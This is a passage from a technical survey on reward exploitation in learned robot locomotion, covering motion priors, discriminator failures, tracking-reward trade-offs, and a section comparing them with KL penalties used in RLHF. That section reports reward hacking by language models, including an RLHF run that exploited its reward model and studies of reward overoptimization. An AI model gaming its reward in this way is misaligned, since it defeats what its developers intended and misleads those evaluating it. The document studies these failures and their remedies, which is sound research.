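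Falling on purpose is a clearer case of exploitation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, trained a 1.8-meter humanoid to sprint, and found that it learned to end episodes early when the style reward could be negative. At −0.1 per step, a 20-second episode of 1,000 steps costs 100, while falling after half a second costs only 2.5. They replaced the style reward with

exp(tanh(0.3 × score)) − 1/e

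which always lies between 0 and 2.35. *KinTwin* (2025), a system that reproduces people's movements with biomechanical models, instead adds a constant that keeps its reward generally positive. Either change removes the incentive to fall. But when every step adds reward, staying upright becomes valuable in itself, which makes a safe shuffle more attractive than a risky flip.

### Imitating only part of the data

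*Mode collapse* occurs when an adversarially trained policy imitates only a few of the motions in its dataset. If style is the only reward, this is an optimization failure, because an ideal discriminator favors reproducing all of the data. With a task reward, imitating only a few motions can be the best strategy, since a robot that only has to walk straight gains little from imitating turns. But Peng and colleagues note that their policies can also ignore motions that would have served the task better.

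In *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022) write that when two motion clips suit the same task, the policy may choose the easier style or learn a hybrid of both. AMP scores a fraction of a second at a time, so it doesn't require the policy to finish a stride in the style it started with. If the task reward doesn't reward a specific movement, the policy may also oscillate between two states.

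Their remedy, Multi-AMP, gives each style its own discriminator and its own recordings. The policy receives a label for the requested style, and only that style's discriminator supplies the style reward. Skills without recordings get no style reward. One policy learned to make a wheeled quadruped drive on four legs, duck under a table and stand up on its hind legs. It eventually did about as well as policies trained for single tasks, but took about 300 more training rounds to learn to stand up. Vollenweider and colleagues compared it with these single-task policies and not with a policy trained on one shared discriminator, so the result doesn't show how often sharing a discriminator causes problems.

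Huang and colleagues made that comparison by training two versions of a policy to stand, turn on the spot, walk and run, one with four discriminators and the other with one. Both versions were trained on the four skills equally often. The table shows the results for a commanded turn rate of 0.6 radians per second.

| Measure | Recorded turn | Four discriminators | Shared discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
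| Turning speed (rad/s) | – | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Time with both feet on the ground | 33% | 32% | 97% |
| Foot lifts per second | – | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| Distance from the recorded turn | 0 | 2.62 | 5.66 |

A robot standing still has a distance of 5.76, so the policy with the shared discriminator had almost stopped turning, though it still stood, walked and ran.

Huang and colleagues then scored several motions with the shared discriminator. Recorded standing scored 1.83, recorded turning 1.56, correct turning by the other policy 1.51, and the collapsed motion only 0.45. That low score is weak evidence by itself, because the discriminator had trained on the collapsed motion. The total rewards are better evidence. Correct turning received about 0.03 more per step than not rotating, entirely from the task reward, so the intended motion was still the best one and the collapse was an optimization failure.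 With a discriminator for turning alone, the margin grew to between 0.10 and 0.12, and the robot learned to step around. Walking and running did not collapse with the shared discriminator because their speed rewards alone penalized standing still by about 0.08.

The failure still came from the reward's design. A shared discriminator measures whether a motion resembles any recording, so a policy that stands naturally earns a high style reward even when the command is to turn. Changing the reward can therefore fix an optimization failure as well as exploitation.

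Other systems from 2026 divide the style reward in similar ways, with mixed evidence that it helps:

- Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillX*, train a humanoid to trap, dribble and shoot a soccer ball. Replacing their skill-specific discriminators with a shared one lowered success from 88.0 to 79.5 percent on dribbling and then shooting. On a longer sequence, success fell only from 81.7 to 79.3 percent, which could be chance with 1,000 trials per version. Separate value networks for each skill mattered much more there, since removing them cut success to 65.0 percent.
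- *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) has one discriminator for each direction in which the robot can dodge, trained on a total of 90 clips of people evading.
- Lu and colleagues don't compare their separate locomotion and recovery discriminators with a single one.
- *T-GMP* keeps one discriminator but also gives it a map of the ground. Without the map, success fell from 96.9 to 81.4 percent on a narrow beam and from 93.8 to 82.4 percent going down stairs, but hardly changed going up.

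*T-GMP* also measures how distinct the robot's movements are on different terrains. Its full method scored 0.127, and ordinary AMP scored 0.095. A version without the model that generates its reference motions scored 0.168, but the paper describes that version's styles as disordered, so a higher score doesn't by itself mean that a policy has learned the right styles.

### When the discriminator becomes too confident

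A discriminator can give too little guidance if it distinguishes the policy's motion from the recordings too easily, a problem called *saturation*. The survey *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that saturation is especially likely early in training, when the policy's motion is far from the data.

Suppose the style reward is log(1 + e^z), where z is the discriminator's raw output, which is GAIL's reward in another form. Raising z from −1 to 0 adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from −6 to −5 adds only 0.004, which random variation in training can easily hide. AMP's least-squares version gives zero for every output of −1 or below. This is an optimization failure because the better motion never gets a lower reward, but the difference is too small to learn from.

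A *Wasserstein* loss replaces the classification with a score. Training raises the average score of recorded motion as far as possible above that of the policy's motion, while a penalty limits how steeply the score can change. If the limit is 1, a motion at distance 6 from the data can score up to 6 less than the data, and one at distance 5 up to 5 less. The policy can therefore still improve its score by moving closer to the data, even when it is far away.

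The scores can also become too large. *HumanMimic* (2023), which uses this loss for humanoid walking, added a soft limit because unbounded scores caused problems. Huang and colleagues apply the tanh function in the reward formula given earlier. Their reward is 0.63 at a score of 0, 0.04 at −5 and 0.002 at −10, so the limit brings back some of the flatness that the Wasserstein loss was meant to remove. Their main ablations don't compare the loss with AMP's original one. A reward that remains informative at a distance also doesn't help if it fails to distinguish the commanded skill from another one. The shared discriminator used the Wasserstein loss too, and the robot still stopped turning.

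A discriminator can use retargeting errors, such as sliding feet, to separate the recordings from the policy's motion. In *PDM*, Zhang and colleagues therefore train two policies at once, one to track the recordings and one to learn the task. The discriminator compares the task policy's motion with the tracking policy's motion instead of with the recordings.

Reducing discriminator saturation doesn't reliably make imitation more accurate. In tests on 12 single clips with no other task, the gap between the discriminator's outputs for the two sources was smaller than AMP's on all 12, but the tracking error was lower on only 7. A simpler method, which recorded a finished tracking policy once and used that recording as AMP's data, had a smaller gap than AMP on 10 clips and a lower error on 6. Both methods helped most with cartwheels and kicks, where retargeting errors probably matter more than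 in walking.

Random exploration also contributes to saturation. Zhang and colleagues froze a trained tracking policy and varied the random noise in its actions, while the imitating policy's noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. When the tracking policy had no noise, the discriminator learned to tell the two policies apart, much as in AMP. When both had the same noise, it barely could. The discriminator was probably detecting the slight shaking that exploration adds to the imitating policy's motion, which clean reference motion lacks. However, imitation was most accurate when the tracking policy's noise was 0.03, and at 0.1 the tracking policy never succeeded.

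Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues produced real exploitation. They rewarded the tracking policy for matching the other policy, and varied how much of the total reward this made up. When matching was the tracking policy's only reward, both policies failed at the task. The matching reward stayed at about 0.69, the value for motions that the discriminator can't tell apart. The policies were imitating each other, and nothing kept either of them close to the recordings. For the real robot, the researchers rewarded the tracking policy only for tracking and for smooth, safe movement.

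In simulated walking with the same task reward, the *PDM* policy did 51 percent less positive mechanical work per meter than AMP at 0.5 m/s and 10 percent less at 1.5 m/s.

### Sums and products of tracking terms

A tracking reward has no discriminator to exploit, but a policy can give up one of its terms to do better on the others. *GPC* (2026), which trains controllers on large collections of motion, adds five terms:

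reward = 0.5 × position + 0.3 × rotation + 0.2 × root height + 0.1 × velocity + 0.1 × angular velocity

If each term ranges from 0 to 1, the maximum sum is 1.2. The table compares this sum with a plain product of the same terms for three hypothetical policies.

| Behavior | Position, rotation and height | Both velocity terms | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything fairly well | 0.8 each | 0.8 each | 0.96 | 0.33 |
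| Perfect poses with a mild tremor | 1 each | 0.5 each | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| Perfect poses with a violent tremor | 1 each | 0 each | 1.00 | 0 |

Both trembling policies score higher than the one that follows everything fairly well when the reward terms are added, but lower when they are multiplied, because a low value in any term then reduces the whole reward. *Unified Simulation, Perception, and Generation of Human Behavior* (2022) uses a product of four terms for this kind of tracking.

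Perfect tracking still earns the most reward under either rule. If the body can reproduce the recording exactly, a tremor is an optimization failure. If it can't, because its motors are too weak or the reference foot floats above the floor, the policy must lose reward on at least one term. A tremor may then earn the highest total the body can achieve, which is exploitation. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to find a smoother policy for the same body and check whether its total is higher.

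Multiplying the five terms gives a policy very little reward early in training, as does *FMP*'s product of task and style rewards. A policy that scores 0.2 on every term gets 0.24 from the sum but only 0.0003 from the product. Starting episodes from recorded poses helps. The product still needs tuning, because the designer has to choose how quickly each term falls as its error grows.

*AMOR* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but trains one policy for a range of weights, which the policy receives as an input. The trade-off remains, but if the robot moves its feet inaccurately or its commands are too rough, the designer can raise the relevant weight without retraining.

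### Joint limits, extra steps and helper forces

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *HiLo*, trained the GR1 humanoid to track a recorded walk. Besides a tracking reward for joint angles and the usual penalties on energy use and jerky commands, they use this reward to keep the torso from swaying:

0.5 × exp(−30 × (1 − |g_z|))

Here |g_z| is 1 when the torso is vertical. The reward falls from 0.5 to 0.45 at a tilt of 5 degrees and to 0.08 at 20 degrees. Because of the absolute value, an upside-down torso would also earn the full 0.5, but ending the episode after a fall prevents this.

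That rule didn't stop the robot from driving its joints to their limits. The *HiLo* reward has no term for joint limits, so this gait may well have earned the highest total, which would make it exploitation. A joint resting on its mechanical stop can also carry load without precise control, much as the backward-bending knees did in Schumacher and colleagues' simulated humans. Zhang, Weng and colleagues remedied this by ending the episode whenever a joint passed 95 percent of its limit. The resulting policy avoided extreme joint positions in a second simulator and walked on the real robot. The researchers don't report either gait's reward or how often joints reached their limits with and without this termination rule.

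Policies can also use extreme postures to get more from their motors. Huang and colleagues' sprinter averaged 7.14 m/s over 100 meters. At the highest speed they tested on hardware, its hip and knee motors were at about 99 percent of their torque limits. At still higher speeds, the robot lowered its body and swung its arms too far, and no recording was fast enough to provide a better example. The policy probably gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost in style. If so, this is exploitation, and longer training wouldn't correct it.

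Small corrective steps are harder to classify. Suppose an extra step lowers the tracking reward from 0.9 to 0.5 for 0.2 seconds. At 30 decisions per second, the policy loses 2.4 reward in total. A fall with ten seconds left in the episode loses 270, before discounting. If the robot can't otherwise keep its balance, the designer would want it to take the step, even though the recording doesn't contain one. Continued stepping is a fault if the robot could stand still, but a policy that stood still would then earn more reward, so persistent shuffling is usually an optimization failure.

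*Residual forces* let a policy exploit the tracking reward more directly. Some policies can apply an external force to the simulated character's pelvis. *Unified Simulation, Perception, and Generation of Human Behavior* reports that this makes control much more robust, which is useful when the recorded motion doesn't quite fit the body. But if the reward doesn't penalize the force, a policy can earn a high tracking reward without learning to balance. For a 55-kilogram character, an upward force of 100 newtons supports almost a fifth of its weight, so its leg torques are too low. A simple test for this exploitation is to switch the force off and see whether the character falls.

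*KinTwin* allows such forces but penalizes them. The policy can still use a small force if it improves tracking enough, even though a real robot has no such force. Yu and colleagues instead reduced their helper spring to zero during training, so the final policy had to walk without it.

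## Motion priors compared with KL penalties toward a reference policy

Language models also learn to exploit flawed rewards, and their developers use a remedy related to a motion prior. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second network learns to predict those judgments, and the language model trains to maximize the predicted score. The prediction is most reliable for text like the text people judged, so developers penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is a KL divergence:

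KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over actions a drawn from π of log( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) )

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the *reference policy*, which in RLHF is the model before this training began. The divergence is zero when both policies give every action the same probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. An action with a probability of 0.5 under π and 0.05 under π₀ contributes log 10, or 2.3 nats. Training maximizes

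average reward − β × average KL over the states that π reaches

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target.

### Actions in a state and states visited

A motion prior has the same purpose, but its details differ. The table compares the penalty used in RLHF with AMP.

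| | KL penalty in RLHF | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Probabilities of actions in a given state | Pairs of successive states that the policy visits |
| Reference | A policy that can run | Recordings without actions |
| Divergence | KL | Chi-squared, according to Peng and colleagues |
| Largest penalty | Unlimited | Loss of the whole style reward |

A reference policy outputs a distribution over actions in any state, even after a stumble that appears in no recording, although those actions may be poor. A designer who has only recordings must train a policy to track them before using a KL penalty.

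The policies that Peng and colleagues train for AMP choose each action from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a fixed spread. For two such distributions with the same standard deviation, the KL is

½ × (shift in the average / standard deviation)²

This penalizes violent commands heavily. Vibrating a stiff joint by 0.05 radians at 25 Hz requires target swings of about 0.56 radians, as calculated earlier. If the reference policy holds its targets steady with a standard deviation of 0.25 radians, the swings add 2.5 nats of KL divergence per joint at every step.

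A small, steady bias adds little KL divergence per step but can carry the robot far off course. Shifting an action by a tenth of its standard deviation adds only 0.005 nats. Suppose the random variation in each action pushes the robot sideways with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, and nothing brings it back. After 3,600 steps, or two minutes at 30 decisions per second, the reference policy's sideways position has a standard deviation of 60 centimeters. A policy that shifts every action by that tenth in the same direction has moved 3.6 meters on average. That is six standard deviations, a distance the reference policy would reach in about one run in a billion.

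The KL also adds up to 18 nats over the two minutes, so the penalty does reflect the drift. But the reward accumulates too, so with β = 1, the drift still increases the penalized objective if it raises the reward by more than 0.005 per step.

AMP compares states, but it might also miss this drift because its discriminator doesn't receive the robot's position in the world. It could detect a similar drift in an input it does receive, such as the knee angles.

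### A definition of reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that a penalty should compare *occupancy measures*, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with early steps counting for more. A policy's return depends only on its occupancy measure and the reward.

They first define reward hacking. Training maximizes a *proxy reward* in place of the true reward, which nobody can write down. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some *base policy* visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

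One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so it is a reasonable proxy for commute time. When an algorithm maximizes average speed, an autonomous car stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Highway traffic then flows freely and the average speed rises, but the cars on the ramp never arrive.

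The definition excludes rewards unrelated to the designer's goal, because they aren't proxies for it, and mediocre policies that still beat the base policy. Whether a degenerate gait counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the base policy. A vibrating gait counts if the base policy walks well, but it may not if the base policy falls over.

### What the theorem guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement over the base policy:

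true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, over the new policy's visits, of

(new policy's occupancy / base policy's occupancy) − 1

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the square root is 1.2, and the true reward must rise by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the square root is 1.8, and the true reward could fall by as much as 0.375 standard deviations.

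The proof requires that the new policy visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. The designer also can't measure r without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the lower bound never rises above zero.

They also prove that penalties on action distributions offer no such guarantee in general. In their counterexample, the policy starts in a good state and can move to a bad one, to which the proxy wrongly gives a higher reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy has a 1 percent chance of leaving the good state at each step, and the new policy has a 2 percent chance. The two action distributions differ by 0.004 nats, but the new policy spends a third less of its discounted time in the good state. If r is 0.5, the proxy rises by 0.08 and the true reward falls by the same amount, while the average KL is about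 0.0003. The theorem extends this to any divergence of the same family, including chi-squared, however it is scaled.

The difference between penalizing a policy's actions and penalizing their outcomes matters less for language models. If the whole answer counts as one action, the two penalties are identical. If each token is an action, they are still equal when both are measured by KL divergence, because only one sequence of tokens produces each text. This equivalence doesn't hold for locomotion, because many sequences of joint commands can bring a robot to practically the same pose.

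### A discriminator that estimates the divergence

The occupancy of a complex policy has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, much as AMP does. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It runs both the current policy and the base policy.
2. It trains a discriminator to tell their states and actions apart. An ideal discriminator outputs d, the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies.
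3. It subtracts a penalty proportional to e^d from the proxy reward.
4. PPO updates the policy with the adjusted reward.

If a state and action are ten times as common under the new policy, e^d is 10 and d is about 2.3. For a KL penalty, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of d instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, none of which involves locomotion: the traffic simulation, lockdown decisions in a pandemic, insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, RLHF, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

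| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
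| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. Penalizing divergence in occupancy rather than in actions helped most in the glucose task. The proxy reward there includes the cost of insulin, so a policy can save money by slightly reducing each dose. Each dose stays close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, much as the robot drifts sideways.

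In the traffic simulation, penalties on actions did nearly as well as penalties on occupancy. A chi-squared penalty that compared only states did worse there, scoring −2.18. On the pandemic task, no method came close to the result of training on the true reward.

The table reports each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally wouldn't have. The choice of strength can be critical. In the traffic simulation, a KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −45.7 at a strength of 0.0001 and −1.33 at 0.00025.

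In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty's main advantage was consistency. Across the five runs, a separate language model preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's in 52.0 to 54.0 percent of comparisons. With a KL penalty, the range was 11.9 to 53.8 percent, because one run ended in reward hacking.

A designer with only motion capture data couldn't run this algorithm unchanged, because it needs the base policy's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that uses only states, but it applies only if neither the true reward nor the proxy reward depends on the action. The true reward does depend on the action if the designer cares about torque or jerky commands.

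### Whether AMP minimizes a chi-squared divergence

Peng and colleagues write that AMP's least-squares objective minimizes the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the data and the policy's motion, but the original derivation they cite, by Mao and colleagues, doesn't support this reading. If the claim held, AMP would already have much of what Laidlaw and colleagues recommend.

The derivation uses three numbers: the discriminator's target for generated samples (a), its target for real ones (b), and the output that the generator tries to obtain (c). The chi-squared result requires

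b − a = 2 and b − c = 1

AMP's targets of −1 for the policy and 1 for the data meet the first condition. AMP doesn't meet the second because its style reward peaks at an output of 1, so c is also 1 and b − c is 0. Meeting it would require a reward that peaks at an output of 0, where the discriminator can't distinguish the policy from the data. Mao and colleagues offer c = b as an alternative, to make samples look as real as possible, and found that it performed similarly for images. They do not claim the chi-squared result for that choice.

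Even when both conditions hold, the result doesn't compare the data directly with the generated samples. It compares the sum of the two distributions with twice the generated one. With q for the data and p for the generated samples, the divergence is

sum of (p − q)² / (p + q)

which can never exceed 2. The divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem has only the base policy's occupancy in the denominator, so it has no upper limit.

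AMP's reward does correspond to a divergence of its own. With an ideal discriminator, the average style reward falls short of its maximum of 0.75 by the average, over the policy's motion, of

(p / (p + q))² − ¼

This shortfall is zero only when the policy matches the data exactly. The table shows how much one movement adds to each average, depending on how much more often the policy makes it than the reference does.

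| Policy's frequency relative to the reference | KL | Chi-squared | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 0.7 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 9 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 999 | 0.75 |
| Never in the reference | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.75 |

AMP distinguishes well between common and rare movements in the data, but it hardly distinguishes rare movements from impossible ones. It also clips the style reward at zero, so a gait that already earns no style reward is not penalized further for becoming stranger, and a large enough task reward can compensate for the lost style reward.

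Laidlaw and colleagues also capped their penalty because it could grow large enough to cause numerical problems. The caps ranged from 0.1 for the pandemic task to 10 billion for the glucose task, where the cap probably had almost no effect.

### KL penalties in locomotion

Researchers have also used KL penalties to train simulated bodies, often with a reference policy that learns alongside the task policy. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) describes the basic idea. The reference, or *default policy*, doesn't receive some of the task policy's information, such as the location of the goal, so it has to learn behavior that is useful whatever the goal is.

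*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) uses a KL penalty toward a learned reference policy to train a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom to follow a moving target. The task policy receives the humanoid's joint readings and the target's location. The reference policy receives only the joint readings and is trained to imitate the task policy. It learned to move forward in various directions, with occasional sharp turns. The KL divergence between the two policies stayed low while the humanoid walked toward a target, rose sharply when a new target appeared, and fell again once the humanoid had turned.

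The penalty also helped exploration. In another task, a four-legged body had to push a box to one place and then walk to another. Most policies learned to walk to the goal but never discovered the reward for moving the box. Learning was fastest with a reference policy that received the joint readings and the box's position, but not the goals. A reference with all the information copies the task policy, so it provides little guidance.

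With the weight β at 1, the ideal policy has a simple form:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × exp(advantage of a)

where the advantage measures how much better the action is than average, with future KL costs included. An action with an advantage of 2 becomes about seven times as likely as under the reference. An action that the reference never takes stays at zero.

A KL penalty toward a reference policy doesn't make a gait natural by itself. Tirumala and colleagues learned the reference from task policies without motion capture, so if those policies shuffle, the reference can learn to shuffle too. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) gets human-like movement from a low-level latent-code controller of the kind described earlier, which is learned from motion capture and restricts how the body moves. A KL penalty then encourages useful football skills by keeping the players'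 choice of codes close to a mixture of four policies trained on football drills.

Other projects reuse recorded movement mainly through this kind of action space. *Imitate and Repurpose* (Bohez, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2022) trained a skill module on human and dog recordings and reused it for walking and ball dribbling on two real robots, the ANYmal quadruped and the small OP3 humanoid. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (Belli, Modugno and colleagues, 2026), task policies select entries from a fixed codebook of learned movements. The velocity-tracking version ran on a real G1.

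HuMBLE, described earlier, comes closest to having the reference policy that a KL penalty needs. A designer could query its human-trained policy in any state and penalize departures from its actions. Zhang and colleagues instead preserve the style with a motion-tracking task. This task measures the motion directly, so it should respond to a slow drift in posture that would barely change a penalty on individual actions.

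### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail when a few outcomes have extremely high rewards. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. When the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, these policies are practically no better than the reference. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

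If the reference policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion episodes. A new policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1 percent of episodes raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.15 nats. A policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 episodes also raises the average by at least 10, but its KL is only 0.0003 nats. If the probability fell exponentially, as e^−t, each policy's KL would be about 10 nats.

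Kwa and colleagues note that comparing occupancy measures doesn't remove this weakness if the divergence is still KL. Chi-squared divergence, by contrast, rises in the example from about 100,000 for the first policy to 100 million for the second. The inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem limits the proxy gain to √χ² standard deviations, so if the reward has finite variance under the base policy, a large gain can't come with a tiny chi-squared divergence. The penalty must then remain uncapped.

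The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF more often produces a policy with both a high reward and a high KL. They also tested two open reward models for language and found their scores consistent with light tails. When they searched for high-scoring text, they found little to exploit. Using the best text they found in 1 percent of answers would add about 13 nats of KL and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

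Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that optimizing the reward improves the true value either. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the KL penalty lets the true value grow without limit. But in earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that quality declines when a language model optimizes its reward too far. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depend on the true value, for example because the features that wrongly raise the score also make the answer worse.

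Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, though it can distort a task such as stock trading, where rare large gains and losses matter. It suits velocity tracking better, because exceeding the commanded speed has no benefit. The usual exponential speed reward never exceeds 1, so it can't have a heavy tail, but policies can still exploit it, as the vibrating quadruped did.

A reward equal to raw forward speed has no such limit. If a policy could trigger a contact error like the one that threw a can at 22 meters per second, it would gain far more reward in a single step than it could lose from AMP's style reward, which is at most 1.

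## Whether motion priors solve reward misspecification or move it

Designers use motion priors because nobody has a formula for a good gait. Escontrela and colleagues concluded that learned style rewards "circumvent the need to define complex hand-designed style rewards". A skeptic could answer that the designer still specifies the gait, but in a different form. Laidlaw and colleagues make this objection to constrained reinforcement learning, which they say "simply shifts the difficulty of designing a reward function" to the choice of constraints and weights.

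### The relocation argument

Applied to motion priors, the objection has seven steps:

1. The designer chooses the motion clips.
2. The designer chooses how to retarget them to the robot.
3. The designer chooses which features the discriminator receives.
4. The designer chooses the weight of the style reward.
5. The designer writes the task reward.
6. A mistake in any of these can favor a gait that the designer would reject.
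7. So the specification problem has moved from the style formula to these choices.

The first five steps describe AMP. There is good evidence for the sixth, much of it from *PhysHSI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used AMP to train a Unitree G1 to carry boxes, sit, lie down and stand up. The robot walks like a model on a catwalk because the people in its walking clips did. Without the filter that smooths the retargeted clips, the policy copied their jitter. Its human-likeness score for sitting, which a vision-language model rated from 0 to 5, fell from 4.77 to 1.33.

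The features also mattered. Success at carrying boxes fell from 79 to 55 percent when the data and the discriminator's input left out the object's position. This may be an optimization failure, since the discriminator could no longer guide the robot from one stage of the task to the next.

The evidence is weaker for the style weight. *Learning to Walk in Costume* compares weights from 0.4 to 0.9 on Cosmo, a humanoid built to look like a film character. The average of its motion, task and safety scores varied only from 0.719 to 0.733, much less than the standard deviation of about 0.11. Safety was best at a weight of 0.4, but no weight in this range ruined the gait.

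The argument therefore shows that the designer can still make mistakes, but not that motion priors *merely* move the problem. That would require the new choices to be as hard to get right as the old ones. Any method needs some information about what the designer wants, so the fact that the designer must make choices doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on how much the designer must specify, how much damage a mistake does and how easily someone can notice it.

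### Hand-written terms in recent AMP systems

If motion priors replaced reward engineering, AMP systems would need only a task reward. The table gives the number of hand-written reward terms in four systems, counting each separately scored quantity as one term.

| System | Task terms | Other hand-written terms |
|---|---|---|
| Escontrela and colleagues, quadruped | 2 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues, walking in a set style | 2 | 7 |
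| Wang and colleagues, carrying a box | 8 | 7 |
| *Learning to Walk in Costume* | 2 | 4 |
| Lu and colleagues, walking, running and getting up | 1 group | 4 groups |

The claim holds for the quadruped, where AMP replaced all 13 style terms of the hand-written reward and the policy worked on a real robot. The three humanoid systems kept more hand-written terms. Wang and colleagues penalize joint velocity, joint acceleration, torque, changes in action, and violations of joint position, velocity and torque limits. Lu and colleagues name groups of terms for smoothness, posture, energy and falling, but don't list the terms in each group.

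Wang and colleagues also trained a version without AMP, which needed eight hand-written gait terms instead, including trunk height, foot clearance and the distance between the feet. AMP therefore removed 8 of the 15 terms that didn't describe the task. In scenes like those in the recordings, the AMP policy carried the box successfully in 91 percent of trials, compared with 73 percent for the hand-written version, and scored 4.00 for human-likeness, compared with 1.67.

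Most of the remaining terms protect the hardware. Cosmo has rigid shells that a hard landing could damage, so its additional terms keep the feet flat, control their height and discourage stumbling. Without the terms for stumbling or foot height, Cosmo stepped faster and its footfalls produced spikes of force.

Counting reward terms leaves out other work the designer does. Wang and colleagues marked by hand the frames in which a person picks up or puts down an object, added a smoothness loss, and increased the style weight during training. Lu and colleagues set the tilt at which their recovery discriminator takes over. The task reward for box carrying also has fixed numbers, such as a walking speed of 0.85 m/s. AMP was never meant to supply these numbers, so the designer still has to choose them correctly.

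### What a recording can supply

The strongest reply to the relocation argument is that recordings contain information nobody can write down. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), which tries to do without recordings, acknowledges that hand-written objectives often miss the fluidity and subtle timing of human walking. *Predictive Style Matching* (2026) measures how much recordings can help. Its policy follows a style predicted from the command and the robot's recent leg movements. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reduced the distance from human motion from 2.41 to 0.31 for the upper body and from 0.81 to 0.21 for the gait, with similar errors in following the commanded velocity. Some improvement was likely because the method trains for closeness to human motion, but a designer would struggle to write a formula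 for arm movement that came as close.

Errors in recordings can also do less damage than errors in a formula. Suppose a tenth of the transitions in a dataset come from a person limping. The ideal AMP discriminator gives these average style rewards:

| Policy | Average style reward |
|---|---|
| Limps a tenth of the time, as in the data | 0.75 |
| Never limps | 0.72 |
| Always limps | 0.17 |

A policy that never limps loses only 0.03, which a small advantage in the task could outweigh. A policy that exploits a loophole in a reward formula, however, earns reward every time it does so. For example, when the reward measured speed along the robot's own forward axis, each dive toward the floor earned the full reward.

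This protection disappears if the error is present throughout the dataset. A normal walk would then be the unusual motion, and the discriminator would penalize it. The catwalk gait and the jitter that Wang and colleagues found were errors of this kind.

Recordings are also easy to reuse. Wang and colleagues used the same 11 walking and standing sequences for all four of their tasks with objects or furniture. To make the robot walk like a dinosaur, they switched to three clips of a person walking that way and kept a task reward with only two terms, which spared them the substantial work of writing a formula for that walk.

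Finally, *Learning to Walk in Costume* points out that a reference motion shows what the robot should look like, so a developer who has watched the recording can quickly spot a deviation. Predicting the gait from a list of 13 weights is much harder, but the recording helps only with faults that a developer can see.

### Unusual bodies, limps and hidden loads

The robot Cosmo is built differently from a person. Its head weighs 4 of its 25 kilograms, and its shells restrict its legs. Human motion clips alone weren't enough to train it to walk safely, partly because they covered only a few speeds, so the researchers added recordings of Cosmo walking under a conventional controller. Without these, the AMP policy took rapid steps and barely lifted its feet, much like the degenerate gaits that a style reward is supposed to prevent. The researchers therefore needed a working gait for Cosmo before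 they could use AMP to train an expressive one.

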